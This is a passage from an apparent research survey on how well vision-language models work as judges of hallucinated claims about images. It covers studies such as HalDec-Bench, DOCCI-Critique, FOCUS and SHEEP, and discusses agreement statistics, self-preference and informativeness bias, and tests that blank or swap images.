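The checklist may explain both problems. A judge that goes through a list of expected features will flag any that are missing, and GPT-4o reported missing visual features ten times as often as people did. Invented details are not on the list. GPT-4o was also instructed to flag hallucinated content separately, but Oamen and colleagues found that it accepted plausible fabrications as valid. It may also have recorded some fabrications as another type of error, such as a wrong number, so 7% could understate how many it detected. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer judge might do better with the same checklist.

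Patel and colleagues also gave the judge a checklist, but the people who graded the same outputs never saw it and decided only whether each output was a correct response to the request. The judge's verdict counted as "correct" only if it found that the output met every item on the list. The judge and the people agreed on 70.8% of the 1,499 outputs, with a Scott's pi of 0.41. Scott's pi is like kappa, but calculates chance agreement from how often the two sides together use each label.

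Agreement on most kinds of output was weaker than the overall figure. Scott's pi was 0.28 for images, 0.31 for video, 0.34 for text and 0.45 for audio, with an average of about 0.34 when weighted by the number of outputs. Pooling can raise the figure because some kinds of output are correct more often than others. A judge gets some credit for following that difference, even if it is poor at telling good images from bad ones.

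Loosening the rule that every item must pass raised agreement only to 73.2%, so the strict rule was not the main cause of disagreement. A small review of the disagreements found errors by the judge, such as mistaking a 30-second recording for a 20-second one, and checklists that did not allow for every good answer. Outputs that the judge accepted but a person rejected were often edited pictures that no longer matched the original, even though the judge had the original for comparison. This task differs from labelling visual claims, but the failure is relevant because the judge overlooked a visible mismatch.

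The Gemma 3 judge on SHEEP worked from the image, without a reference or checklist. Its average accuracy on the random VLM answers was 52%, even though a label counted as correct if any of the three annotators had chosen it. Most annotations on these answers reported no hallucination, so a program that always answered "none" would have scored more than 50%. The judge missed many of the hallucinations that people found in the random sample, and many of the errors it reported in the other VLM answers were false alarms. It also had to give one label to a whole answer, which is harder than checking a single claim.

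These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a reference. But in both studies with a kappa above 0.8, the judges had a text stating the expected content, and people could apply the same standard. For claims about users' own photos, where no such text exists, the SHEEP result is the closest match in the table, although it comes from one open model and difficult images.

### Ranking models and labelling sentences

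A judge that is often wrong about single sentences can still rank models in nearly the right order. In *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges label sentences and rank models, using the DOCCI-Critique benchmark. Fourteen VLMs each described the same 100 photographs, producing 1,400 captions with 10,216 sentences. Five people checked every sentence against the photo and labelled it entailment, neutral, contradiction or nothing to assess. They also explained errors in writing, such as a sentence that put the number 16 on the side of a racing car in a mural when it was on the front.

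If most of the five chose neutral or contradiction, the sentence counts as an error. To test a judge, Gordon and colleagues compared its verdicts on single sentences with these labels. They also ranked the 14 VLMs by the share of their sentences that the judge accepted, and compared that ranking with the human one. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Spearman correlation with the human ranking | AUROC on sentences | Macro-F1 on sentences |
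|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.86 | 76% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 65% | 0.36 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.52 | 67% | 0.58 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.37 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Emu3-Chat | 0.06 | 51% | 0.50 |

LLaVA-OneVision ranks the models well, and its correlation stays between 0.85 and 0.89 when the ranking instead uses the share of fully correct captions or the average share of correct sentences per caption. But its macro-F1 on sentences is only 0.58. Accepting every sentence would give about 0.44, since about 80% of them are correct. Janus-Pro has the same macro-F1 but ranks the models much less accurately. Qwen2.5-VL ranks them better than Janus-Pro, although its macro-F1 is lower than accepting every sentence would give.

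A judge can rank models correctly even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because errors average out over hundreds of sentences. Suppose a judge rejects half of the false sentences and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. It will reject 10% of the sentences from a model that makes no errors, and 0.4 percentage points more for each percentage point of false sentences in a model's output. Human labelers marked 54% of MiniGPT-4's sentences and 3% of GPT-4o's as wrong. The judge would reject about 32% of all MiniGPT-4's sentences and 11% of GPT-4o's, so it would rank the two models correctly but understate the gap between them.

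The same judge would struggle to separate models with similar error rates. People found errors in 3.9% of Gemini-1.5-Flash's sentences and 2.9% of GPT-4o's. On average, the judge would reject 11.6% and 11.2%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. With roughly 1,200 sentences from one model and 600 from the other, chance would typically shift the gap by about 1.6 points, so the judge might well rank the two models in the wrong order. The calculation also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, which real judges may not do.

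High correlations can hide this problem when most of the models are far apart. In DOCCI-Critique, the average share of correct sentences ranges from 45.6% to 97.1%, but the top three models are within two points of each other. A judge that reversed the order of those three and ranked the rest correctly would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, even though its ranking would be useless for choosing between the best models.

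With few models, a correlation is even less informative. In the study of scientific charts, GPT-4o's ranking of four VLMs had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking, the value that results from swapping two neighbours. On single descriptions, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's was 0.58. GPT-4o also scored the descriptions an average of 15 points out of 100 lower than people did. The gap was 9 points for Gemma 3's descriptions and 26 for GPT-5.2's, so GPT-4o's scores showed GPT-5.2 leading Gemma 3 by about 16 points less than people's scores did.

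Some of the judges in DOCCI-Critique belong to the same families as the models they rank, and GPT-4o is both a judge and a ranked model. The correlations between its rankings and the human rankings were still between 0.92 and 0.99. This does not rule out favouritism, because people also ranked GPT-4o first, so a judge that favoured it could not have moved it any higher.

### A judge trained on human labels

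Gordon and colleagues also trained their own judge, VNLI-Critique. They started from PaliGemma 2, an open VLM from Google, in a version with about 10 billion parameters. To get a wide range of realistic mistakes, they had more than 70 variants of PaliGemma 2 describe photographs, and people labelled the sentences in the same way as for DOCCI-Critique. The judge learned two tasks from this data:

- Classification: the judge receives the image, the earlier part of the caption and one sentence, and answers yes or no to whether the sentence matches the image.
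- Critique: the judge receives the same input, together with the information that the sentence is wrong, and explains the mistake. The training target was the longest explanation that an annotator had written.

VNLI-Critique's ranking of the 14 VLMs had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the human ranking, depending on the measure. Gemini-2.0-Flash, which wasn't trained specifically for the task, reached 0.96 to 0.98. VNLI-Critique also has an advantage on DOCCI-Critique, because its training captions came from models fine-tuned on photos and descriptions from the same collection and were labelled using the same annotation procedure.

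Tests on outside data are more informative. On M-HalDetect, the 2023 dataset of labelled image descriptions, VNLI-Critique had a macro-F1 of 0.76, the highest in the comparison. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model not trained for this task, had 0.75. It scored only 0.36 on DOCCI-Critique, so an untrained judge's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another. Two judges with almost equal scores on M-HalDetect can also differ greatly on other datasets.

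The drop may partly reflect a bias towards one answer. Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold between yes and no, fell sharply from 81% on M-HalDetect to 65% on DOCCI-Critique. At 65%, the model can still partly distinguish correct sentences from incorrect ones. A macro-F1 of 0.36 suggests that it also gave one of the two answers far too often. A developer with some labelled sentences could fix part of this by moving the threshold.

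In one experiment, a language model rewrote sentences using VNLI-Critique's critiques of what was wrong with them. Gordon and colleagues report that this improved the factual accuracy of incorrect sentences by 46% on one set of captions and 51% on another, and human evaluators confirmed the improvement. A revision can succeed only if the critique identifies the actual mistake, so this is some evidence that the judge often identifies the error as well as assigning a label.

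### Finding an error and naming its type

A judge may notice that something is wrong with a claim but misidentify the problem. Contradicted and unverifiable are different types of problem, so a three-label scheme needs a judge that can tell them apart, even if the judge does well on a two-label test.

People also find it hard to tell types of hallucination apart. In SHEEP, agreement on the type was only 0.43 for random VLM answers, even when all three annotators had found a hallucination. Annotators often confused inventing something with describing something wrongly. If a caption mentions a dog where the photo shows a cat, one annotator may see an invented dog and another a misdescribed cat. The guidelines recommend the second reading when the answer misidentifies an object that exists, but annotators still have to decide whether the caption's dog is meant to be the cat in the photo.

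The Gemma 3 judge made the same confusion. It also labelled errors as misread text or wrong counts much less often than as inventions or wrong descriptions. Mickus and colleagues had to include every answer the judge had placed in either of the two rarer categories to get enough examples. A developer who used the judge's labels to decide what to fix might conclude that the model reads text and counts well, when the judge had under-reported those errors.

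On scientific charts, GPT-4o was also better at detecting errors than at identifying their type. It flagged every description in which people had found an accuracy error, partly because it flagged almost every description. Of its 80 reports of a wrong number, 33 had no match in the human labels. Those 33 could still point to some other real error, so they matter less if someone reads each description afterwards than if someone publishes a breakdown of errors by type.

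Merging contradicted and unverifiable into one label hides cases where the judge confuses the two. In the invented example, the judge labeled 15 contradicted claims unverifiable and 5 unverifiable claims contradicted. With the merged label, all 20 would count as correct. That is harmless only if both kinds of claim get the same treatment, such as deletion.

### Whether anyone has checked the unverifiable label

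None of the studies in this section reports how well a judge recognises unverifiable claims. SHEEP's annotators marked both unverifiable and false claims as hallucinations. DOCCI-Critique's annotators could choose "neutral", but the benchmark merges that label with "contradiction", and VNLI-Critique answers only yes or no. *ClinHallu*, *HALP* and *Modality Maturity Index* use two labels. In the study of long captions, the third label is "missing", meaning that the caption omits something in the reference. A claim labelled "missing" may be plainly true of the photo, so a kappa of 0.92 on those labels doesn't show how well a judge recognises unverifiable claims.

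Other work only partly fills this gap. The recall figures for neutral in the previous section come from sentences that people wrote, many of them from captions, rather than from VLMs' descriptions of an image. The step-level study's kappa of 0.79 covers all three labels together, so agreement on the rarest one could still be poor. HalDec-Bench leaves out sentences that annotators marked "unknown".

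The unverifiable label is hard to test because a random sample contains few unverifiable claims. The invented table has 50 among 1,000, and the judge labels 25 of them correctly. Even with 50, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 37% to 63%. At the same rate, a typical validation sample of 100 or 200 claims would contain only five or ten, which is far too few to test the label. A researcher has to seek out such claims or create them.

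In their study of scientific charts, Oamen and colleagues made 228 charts that are each missing one detail. They used text recognition to find the words in a chart, and had GPT-4o suggest words that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart. A program then blurred each chosen word until it was unreadable, and people confirmed or replaced the choice. The team made another 215 charts in which the blurred detail can still be inferred, for example from a regular sequence of numbers along an axis.

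They used these charts to test answering models, but the charts would also suit a test of judges. In one example, the category name "Academic Funding" is blurred. A claim that the chart has a category with that name is grounded in the original and unverifiable in the blurred version, so a good judge should change its label between the two. The charts whose blurred detail is recoverable would show whether a judge calls everything blurred unverifiable. Because the blur determines the right label, the test would need far less human labelling than an ordinary validation study.

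The answering models' results suggest that some judges would fail to use "unverifiable" when they should. When asked about a detail that the blur had made unrecoverable, GPT-5.2 gave a made-up answer in 96% of cases. For the "Academic Funding" chart, it answered "Customer Support", which is not a category in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, although the two models' descriptions of the original charts scored almost the same. The prompts did not mention that anything might be unreadable, so a judge with "unverifiable" among its options might do better. But the gap between the two models means that a judge's general ability is a poor guide to how it will use this label.

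## Which visual errors judges miss

How many errors a judge misses depends on the kind of error and on the model that made it. The most detailed evidence comes from HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues' collection of about 104,000 labelled sentences. About 93,000 come from captions that ten VLMs wrote for photographs and other web images. The other 11,000 come from prompts, each paired with a picture that an image generator made from it.

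Annotators marked each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. "Unknown" covered objects too small to recognise and things no image can show, such as smells. Without the unknown sentences, the benchmark has 87,500 correct sentences and 16,800 incorrect ones. When the team rechecked 539 labels, 97% were right.

The judge receives an image and one sentence, and scores how correctly the sentence describes the image from 0 to 100. Saito and colleagues calculate the AUROC separately for each captioning model. The table shows six of the 21 judges and five of the eight captioning models in the main comparison. All figures are percentages.

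| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | Llama-4's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini-3-Pro's | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 80.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 56.2 | 70.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 76.8 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 55.9 | 68.1 |
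| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 have the highest averages, but even a judge with an AUROC of 80% misses many errors. Suppose a judge's scores for correct and incorrect sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets the threshold so that the judge wrongly flags 10% of the correct sentences. The judge then catches about 46% of the incorrect ones if its AUROC is 80%, and about 18% if it is 60%.

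Judges have improved quickly. The average score rose by 12 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and by almost as much from Gemini-2.0-Flash to Gemini-3-Pro. Their successors, which are already out, probably score higher. But on Gemini-3-Pro's captions, the newer judges in the table did little better than the older ones, and Gemini-3-Pro did slightly worse than Gemini-2.0-Flash.

### Stronger models make subtler errors

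The captioning models that score highest on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, tend to make the errors that are hardest for judges to detect. A likely reason is that they describe most of a scene correctly, so their remaining errors are in details that are easy to misread.

Stronger models also write differently, and judges might be reacting to the style. But style cannot explain the gap in judge performance between image generators, because one language model wrote the prompts for all five. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 84.9% on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open generator, but only 67.4% to 72.0% on pictures from four commercial generators made by OpenAI and Google.

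Mistakes in the human labels may explain part of the drop on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. Annotators labelled only about 190 of the 2,483 sentences as incorrect. If they had wrongly given that label to 1.5% of all the sentences, those mistakes would make up a fifth of the 190, and a judge with a true AUROC of 80% would appear to reach only 74%. That is still far above the 50% to 62% that the 21 judges reached. Because so few sentences are labelled incorrect, each judge's score also has a 95% margin of error of about four points.

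As on SHEEP, judges do better on planted errors than on those models make on their own. GPT-5-mini scored 94.6% on FOIL, which swaps single words in human captions, and 92.4% on SugarCrepe, which uses a language model to introduce mistakes, but 69.7% on unaltered captions written by GPT-4o. A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it judges captions. Llama-4 was a better judge than two Qwen models that beat it on MMMU.

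### Directions, numbers and places

Saito and colleagues averaged the judges' scores for incorrect sentences of each error type. These scores should be low, but they were highest for errors of direction and number. For example, one caption said that a cardinal on a fence post had its head turned to the left, and another gave the wrong number of people standing behind a bronze sculpture. Checking whether a picture contains a bird is easier than telling which way the bird faces, and an exact count requires finding every person and counting each only once.

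A follow-up study, *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026), tested whether VLMs could explain the errors in false sentences from HalDec-Bench. The models had to describe what was wrong and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a human one and graded it from 0 to 100.

| Model | Object | Colour | Location | Quantity | Size | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
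| GPT-5 | 78 | 66 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70 | 64 | 60 | 52 | 58 | 64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54 | 44 | 38 | 36 | 30 | 82 |

Of the five types of error in the table, all three models explained object errors best. The two open models did much worse on quantities, while GPT-5 scored only six points lower on quantities than on objects, so stronger models may have less trouble with quantities. But GPT-5 graded its own explanations, which could have raised its scores. InternVL's high score in the last column, where the correct answer is that there is no error, may only mean that it often reports no error whether or not there is one.

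GPT-5 was much worse at showing where the error was. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the human box was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered. GPT-5's boxes met this threshold 34.1% of the time, and a 50% threshold only 17.4% of the time. Drawing boxes seems to be partly a separate skill, though. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on about 35,000 annotated sentences, its box accuracy at the 30% threshold rose from 15.1% to 42.6%, while its explanation score rose only from 54 to 58. A badly placed box is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the error.

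Models also struggle to identify which words in a sentence are wrong. Saito and colleagues gave models sentences known to be false and asked them to mark the error. On average, 24.2% of the passages marked by the best model, a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama-4, overlapped the human-marked passages by at least 30%. A judge can therefore be right to reject a sentence but do so for the wrong reason. People also disagree about exactly where an error starts and ends, as the SHEEP annotations showed, so some of these failures are only differences of judgment.

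Judges leave some errors unmarked. Vázquez and colleagues report that annotators in the SHROOM-Visions competition left 15.5% to 25.5% of the answers unmarked, depending on the language, while the competing systems left 30.7% to 46.0% unmarked. The systems therefore marked nothing in many answers where at least one person had found a hallucination.

### Opening sentences and plausible wording

Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-4, acting as judges, also gave higher average scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not the sentences were correct. The judges saw one sentence at a time and weren't told its position, so something in the sentences themselves must have raised the scores. Captions often open with a general overview, such as "the image captures a tranquil moment in nature". Saito and colleagues suggest that models score such sentences higher because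 they are common in training data.

This preference is partly reasonable, because first sentences contain fewer errors. Among the captioning models, errors were most frequent in the second to fourth sentences. But a judge that favors general-sounding sentences will miss the errors in them.

Judges may also miss errors that sound plausible. Saito and colleagues used the larger Llama-4 to calculate how probable each sentence was when paired with a random image, which largely removes the influence of the right one. The false sentences tended to be more probable than the true ones, and the pattern was similar when the model had the right image. One explanation is that a captioning model hallucinates when it relies too little on the image and writes what usually comes next. For instance, a model trained on many descriptions of kitchens might add a kettle to a stove that has none. The kettle will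 also seem plausible to a judge trained on similar text.

Llama-4 was still a fairly good judge of some models' captions, so it cannot have relied on probability alone. The next section covers how far a verdict depends on the image.

Showing the judge the preceding sentences did not clearly make its visual checks more accurate. It changed GPT-5-mini's AUROC by +1.1 points on ShareGPT's captions, −0.7 on LLaVA's and −1.6 on CogVLM's. For the smaller Llama-4, the longer prompt also led to more replies without a readable score. The judge may still need the context when a claim contains a word like "it".

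### Do judges favour their own captions?

Every judge did badly on Gemini-3-Pro's captions, including Gemini-3-Pro itself, whose AUROC was 54.2%. Its low score could reflect strong self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output too highly, or the captions may simply be difficult. To separate the two explanations, Saito and colleagues divide each AUROC by the judge's average. A ratio below 1 means the judge did worse than usual. The table shows these ratios, calculated from the published scores and averages.

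| Judge | Llama-4's captions | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini-3-Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 (109B) | **0.85** | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | **0.88** | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 1.01 | 0.93 | **0.90** | 0.78 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.95 | **0.68** |

The bold values are for judges scoring their own captions. Each is the lowest in its column except GPT-5's, because GPT-4o did worse than GPT-5 at judging GPT-5's captions.

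This ratio penalizes judges with high averages. If a set of captions were so difficult that every judge scored 50%, which is chance, the ratio would be 0.63 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.76 for GPT-4o, only because Gemini-3-Pro has the higher average. Counting only the points above 50% avoids this. Gemini-3-Pro scores 4.2 points above chance on its own captions, which is 14% of its average of 29.8 points above chance. The same figure for GPT-5 on these captions is 37%, but for the larger Llama-4, which did not write them, it is also only 14%. Gemini-3-Pro's score of 54.2% on its own captions is therefore weak evidence of self-preference, especially with only about 190 incorrect sentences.

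The case is stronger for two other models, the smaller Llama-4 and GPT-4o. Llama-4 keeps 48% of its usual lead over chance when it judges its own captions, while GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro do slightly better than usual on those same captions. GPT-4o keeps 52% of its lead on its own captions, and the other three judges in the table keep at least 80% of theirs on them. Difficulty alone cannot explain these gaps, because the captions were not especially hard for the other judges.

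Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, measured self-preference on a larger scale. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, and then each model scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without. This produced about 1.3 million scores, which the team adjusted in two steps:

1. For each judge, subtract the average of its scores for the twelve captioning models and divide by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how strict the judges are.
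2. For each captioning model, do the same across the twelve judges. This removes differences in quality, because good captions should get high scores from every judge.

The remainder shows whether a judge rates a model's captions higher than the other judges do. All twelve models had a positive value for their own captions, both with and without the human references. Without references, the value was 1.08 for GPT-4o, 1.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, an extreme outlier given that the highest possible value with twelve judges is about 3.3. The values don't show how many points a judge adds to its own captions, because even a small difference can produce a high value when the other judges agree closely.

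In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the image. Most of the other judges gave this caption less than their average score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it full marks. It may have favored its own wording or mistaken the wood for beehives again. Either problem would have the same effect on a hallucination rate, but having another model rewrite the caption in a different style would fix only the first.

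Koyama and colleagues measure quality by the judges' shared opinion, so an error that most judges overlook would count as good captioning. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of language models as judges, instead takes the score that a judge gave its own response and subtracts a separate "gold" judgment of that response. For visual claims, human reference labels could supply the gold judgment.

Self-preference does not appear in every test. On SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues found that the Gemma 3 judge labelled its own answers about as accurately as those of the other VLMs.

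Judges may also favour related models. LLaVA-1.5 rated the captions of two of its successors unusually highly, and Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and training data are the cause. They also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, strongly favoured each other's captions.

Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining five judges in a weighted average trained on human ratings. The combination's bias values for the twelve captioning models ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, whereas single judges' values for their own captions ranged from 0.86 to 3.03. The combination agreed with one set of human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o alone did, and with another set slightly worse.

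### Errors inserted into good answers

Another way to test a judge is to insert a known error into a good answer and see whether the verdict changes. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* with a benchmark called FOCUS, using more recent judges than HalDec-Bench did. They selected 600 questions about images, had Gemini-3.1-Pro answer them, and then had it write altered versions of the answers, each with one kind of error. People checked that the error deserved a lower score. This produced 1,253 pairs of original and altered answers.

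In one pair, three strawberries on a tablecloth become raspberries. In another, the rainbow sprinkles on a cupcake become chocolate ones. A third moves a cardboard tiger from in front of cereal boxes to behind them. Other alterations change a number, reverse a cause and its effect, or add an object that isn't there.

The table shows how often each judge failed, in percent. When judges scored one answer at a time, they failed if they gave the altered answer the same score as the original. In side-by-side comparisons, they failed if they did not choose the original as the better answer. When they had the original as a reference, they failed if they gave the altered answer full marks.

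| Method | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, simple prompt | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| One answer, separate scores for accuracy, clarity and so on | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Side by side, simple prompt | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Side by side, separate verdicts | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| One answer, with the original as reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

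Across all the prompts Khan and colleagues tried, scores for single answers stayed the same in 25% to 48% of cases, and side-by-side comparison failed in 12% to 23%. When judges scored answers singly, they did worst on visible details, such as objects, colours and positions, and on errors of interpretation, such as calling a kimono a sari.

A changed score is weak evidence that the judge noticed the error, because judges also often change their scores after harmless alterations. Khan and colleagues also collected 473 altered answers, such as paraphrases, that deserved the same score as the original. With the simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its score after 58% of the harmful alterations and 57% of the harmless ones. The figures were 56% and 52% for GPT-5.4, and 68% and 57% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The failure rate counts any change as a success, including an increase, so these figures don't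 show whether harmful alterations lowered scores more consistently than harmless ones.

The same problem affects the second row of the table. Scoring several qualities separately appears to help, but it also gives the judge more scores that could change by chance. GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same for 47.8% of the harmless alterations with the simple prompt, but for only 28.4% when it scored qualities separately.

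The side-by-side results are more convincing, because the judge has to choose the right answer. But this comparison was easier than most, because the two answers were identical except for the inserted error, so the judge only had to look where they differed. Answers from two different models would differ in many other ways. Judges also called only 12% to 23% of the harmless pairs equal, so a preference between two answers does not prove that one contains an error.

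FOCUS is only indirect evidence about claim labels. A judge scoring a whole answer may notice the raspberries but decide that one wrong fruit in a long list doesn't justify deducting a point. A judge given only the claim that there are raspberries can't excuse the error that way, and should label it contradicted if it can tell the fruits apart. Also, 131 of the 1,253 alterations only removed a detail or made it vaguer, such as changing "a Tesla" to "a vehicle". Every remaining claim could still be true, in which case a judge would be right to label each one grounded.

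The failure rates therefore don't measure how many contradicted claims a judge would miss. Some of the same failures would probably occur when labeling claims, though, because a judge that can't distinguish a strawberry from a raspberry in the picture will fail with either method. Researchers could measure the miss rate directly by splitting both versions of each answer into claims and having the judge label the ones that differ.

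### Averaging scores and longer reasoning

Averaging two judges' scores usually catches more errors. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5-mini and the smaller Llama-4, the AUROC was 86.0% on ShareGPT's captions, 4.5 points higher than the better judge alone, and 73.9% on GPT-4o's, 4.2 points higher. On Llama-4's own captions, the average was 0.7 points worse than GPT-5-mini alone, because Llama-4 was a much weaker judge there. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, averaging added 1.7 points, but the AUROC was still only 57.9%.

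Averaging repeated runs of one judge also helps. Saito and colleagues had the smaller Llama-4 explain its reasoning before giving a score, with enough randomness that the explanations varied. Averaging five runs raised its AUROC on GPT-4o's captions from 71.1% to 74.4%, and averaging ten raised it to 75.0%.

The effect of reasoning by itself is less consistent. Explaining first improved Llama-4's AUROC by two to four points on most models' captions. For GPT-4.1-mini, the change ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.5. When Khan and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning settings on FOCUS, more reasoning reduced failures when the judge scored one answer about an image, but generally increased them in side-by-side comparisons. They had no access to the models' full reasoning and could not determine why.

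A judge may also notice an error without changing its score. Khan and colleagues had another model check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. Some explanations identified an error although the score had not changed, mostly when the judge had scored a single answer. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so in most of the failures the explanation didn't mention a mistake either.

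## Whether the judge's verdict depends on the image

A judge can label many claims correctly without looking at the image. Suppose an answer about a kitchen photo says there is a kettle on the stove and a giraffe in the sink. Most people could guess without seeing the photo that the first claim is grounded and the second is contradicted. An image-blind judge, whose verdict does not depend on the image, will score well wherever the true claims sound more plausible than the false ones.

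On some test sets, a model can often choose the right label without seeing the image. Xie and colleagues trained a model on only the sentences of SNLI-VE, without the photographs. It chose the right one of three labels for 66.7% of the test sentences, twice the rate of guessing, while a model that also received the photographs reached 71.2%. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) found a similar problem in several benchmarks that ask a model to tell a true caption from an altered one. Language models that saw only the text did as well on these as CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text. The false captions differed systematically from the true ones in length or in how likely their wording was. Filtering did not remove the problem from SugarCrepe, so GPT-5-mini's high score on that benchmark may be partly due to the text alone.

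With real hallucinations, plausibility can mislead in the other direction. The false sentences in HalDec-Bench tended to be more probable than the true ones, so a judge that relied on plausibility alone would probably do worse than chance.

### Judges that prefer the more informative answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with and without the image. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question. The table covers four of the judges on two benchmarks and shows the percentage of each judge's choices that matched people's.

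| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |

Adding the image improved the judges' accuracy very little, by about four percentage points at most. The image may still have changed many verdicts. If it corrects 20 verdicts in 100 and makes 19 others wrong, 39 verdicts have changed but accuracy rises by only one point.

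Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that offers more explanation, facts or context, even when it is wrong. To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative. People agreed with it on 91% and 94% of the pairs sampled from the two benchmarks. The bias is then:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one

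On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a bias of 59 points. Its overall accuracy was 66% because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, its accuracy would be 56%, little better than chance.

In one example, the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the name of a park. One was that the image doesn't show the name, and the other gave an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, but when the same model was asked the question directly, it correctly answered that the name could not be determined. Zou and colleagues say this happens often, but they give only examples, not a count.

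Length explains only part of the bias. After GPT-4o padded the shorter answers without adding information, its own bias as a judge fell from 59 to 45 points. The figures also depend on the human preferences, some of which the team changed. In one case, people preferred an answer that counted 27 flags over one that said there were too many to count. The team reversed that preference because the picture shows far more than 27.

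Their remedy, BIRCH, makes the judge correct the answers before comparing them:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and fixes or removes unsupported details. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text.
3. It compares the original answers with that text and chooses the better one.

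The table compares BIRCH with direct judging and with a simpler method in which the judge first writes its own answer and then uses it as the reference. The figures are for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Method | Overall accuracy | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
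| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

The simpler method makes the judge reject correct details that its own answer omitted. BIRCH avoids this because its reference includes the details of both answers. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points, with the largest gains for stronger models. It roughly doubled the time per comparison for the one judge the team timed.

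Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where the less informative one was better. The judge can also fail to correct a mistake, as when it left "5.2 million" in the reference instead of changing it to 5,200 million. These results may not carry over directly to a judge that labels one claim at a time, because it doesn't choose between answers. But a similar preference for informative answers could lead it to accept a specific detail, such as Earl Grey, that the image does not support.

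### Blank and swapped images

A simple check is to remove the image, or replace it with another, and see whether the verdict changes. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, applied this idea to 26 judges, using 1,804 samples based on images from 29 benchmarks. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after a change to the question, the image or both. The benchmark covers nine types of bias:

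| Type of bias | Change | What the score should do | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominance | Black image | Fall | 0.287 |
| Image-dominance | No question | Fall | 0.317 |
| Response-dominance | Black image and no question | Fall | 0.547 |
| Instruction-misalignment | Unrelated question | Fall | 0.976 |
| Image-misalignment | Unrelated image | Fall | 0.516 |
| Detail-description | Description of the image added to the question | Stay the same | 0.856 |
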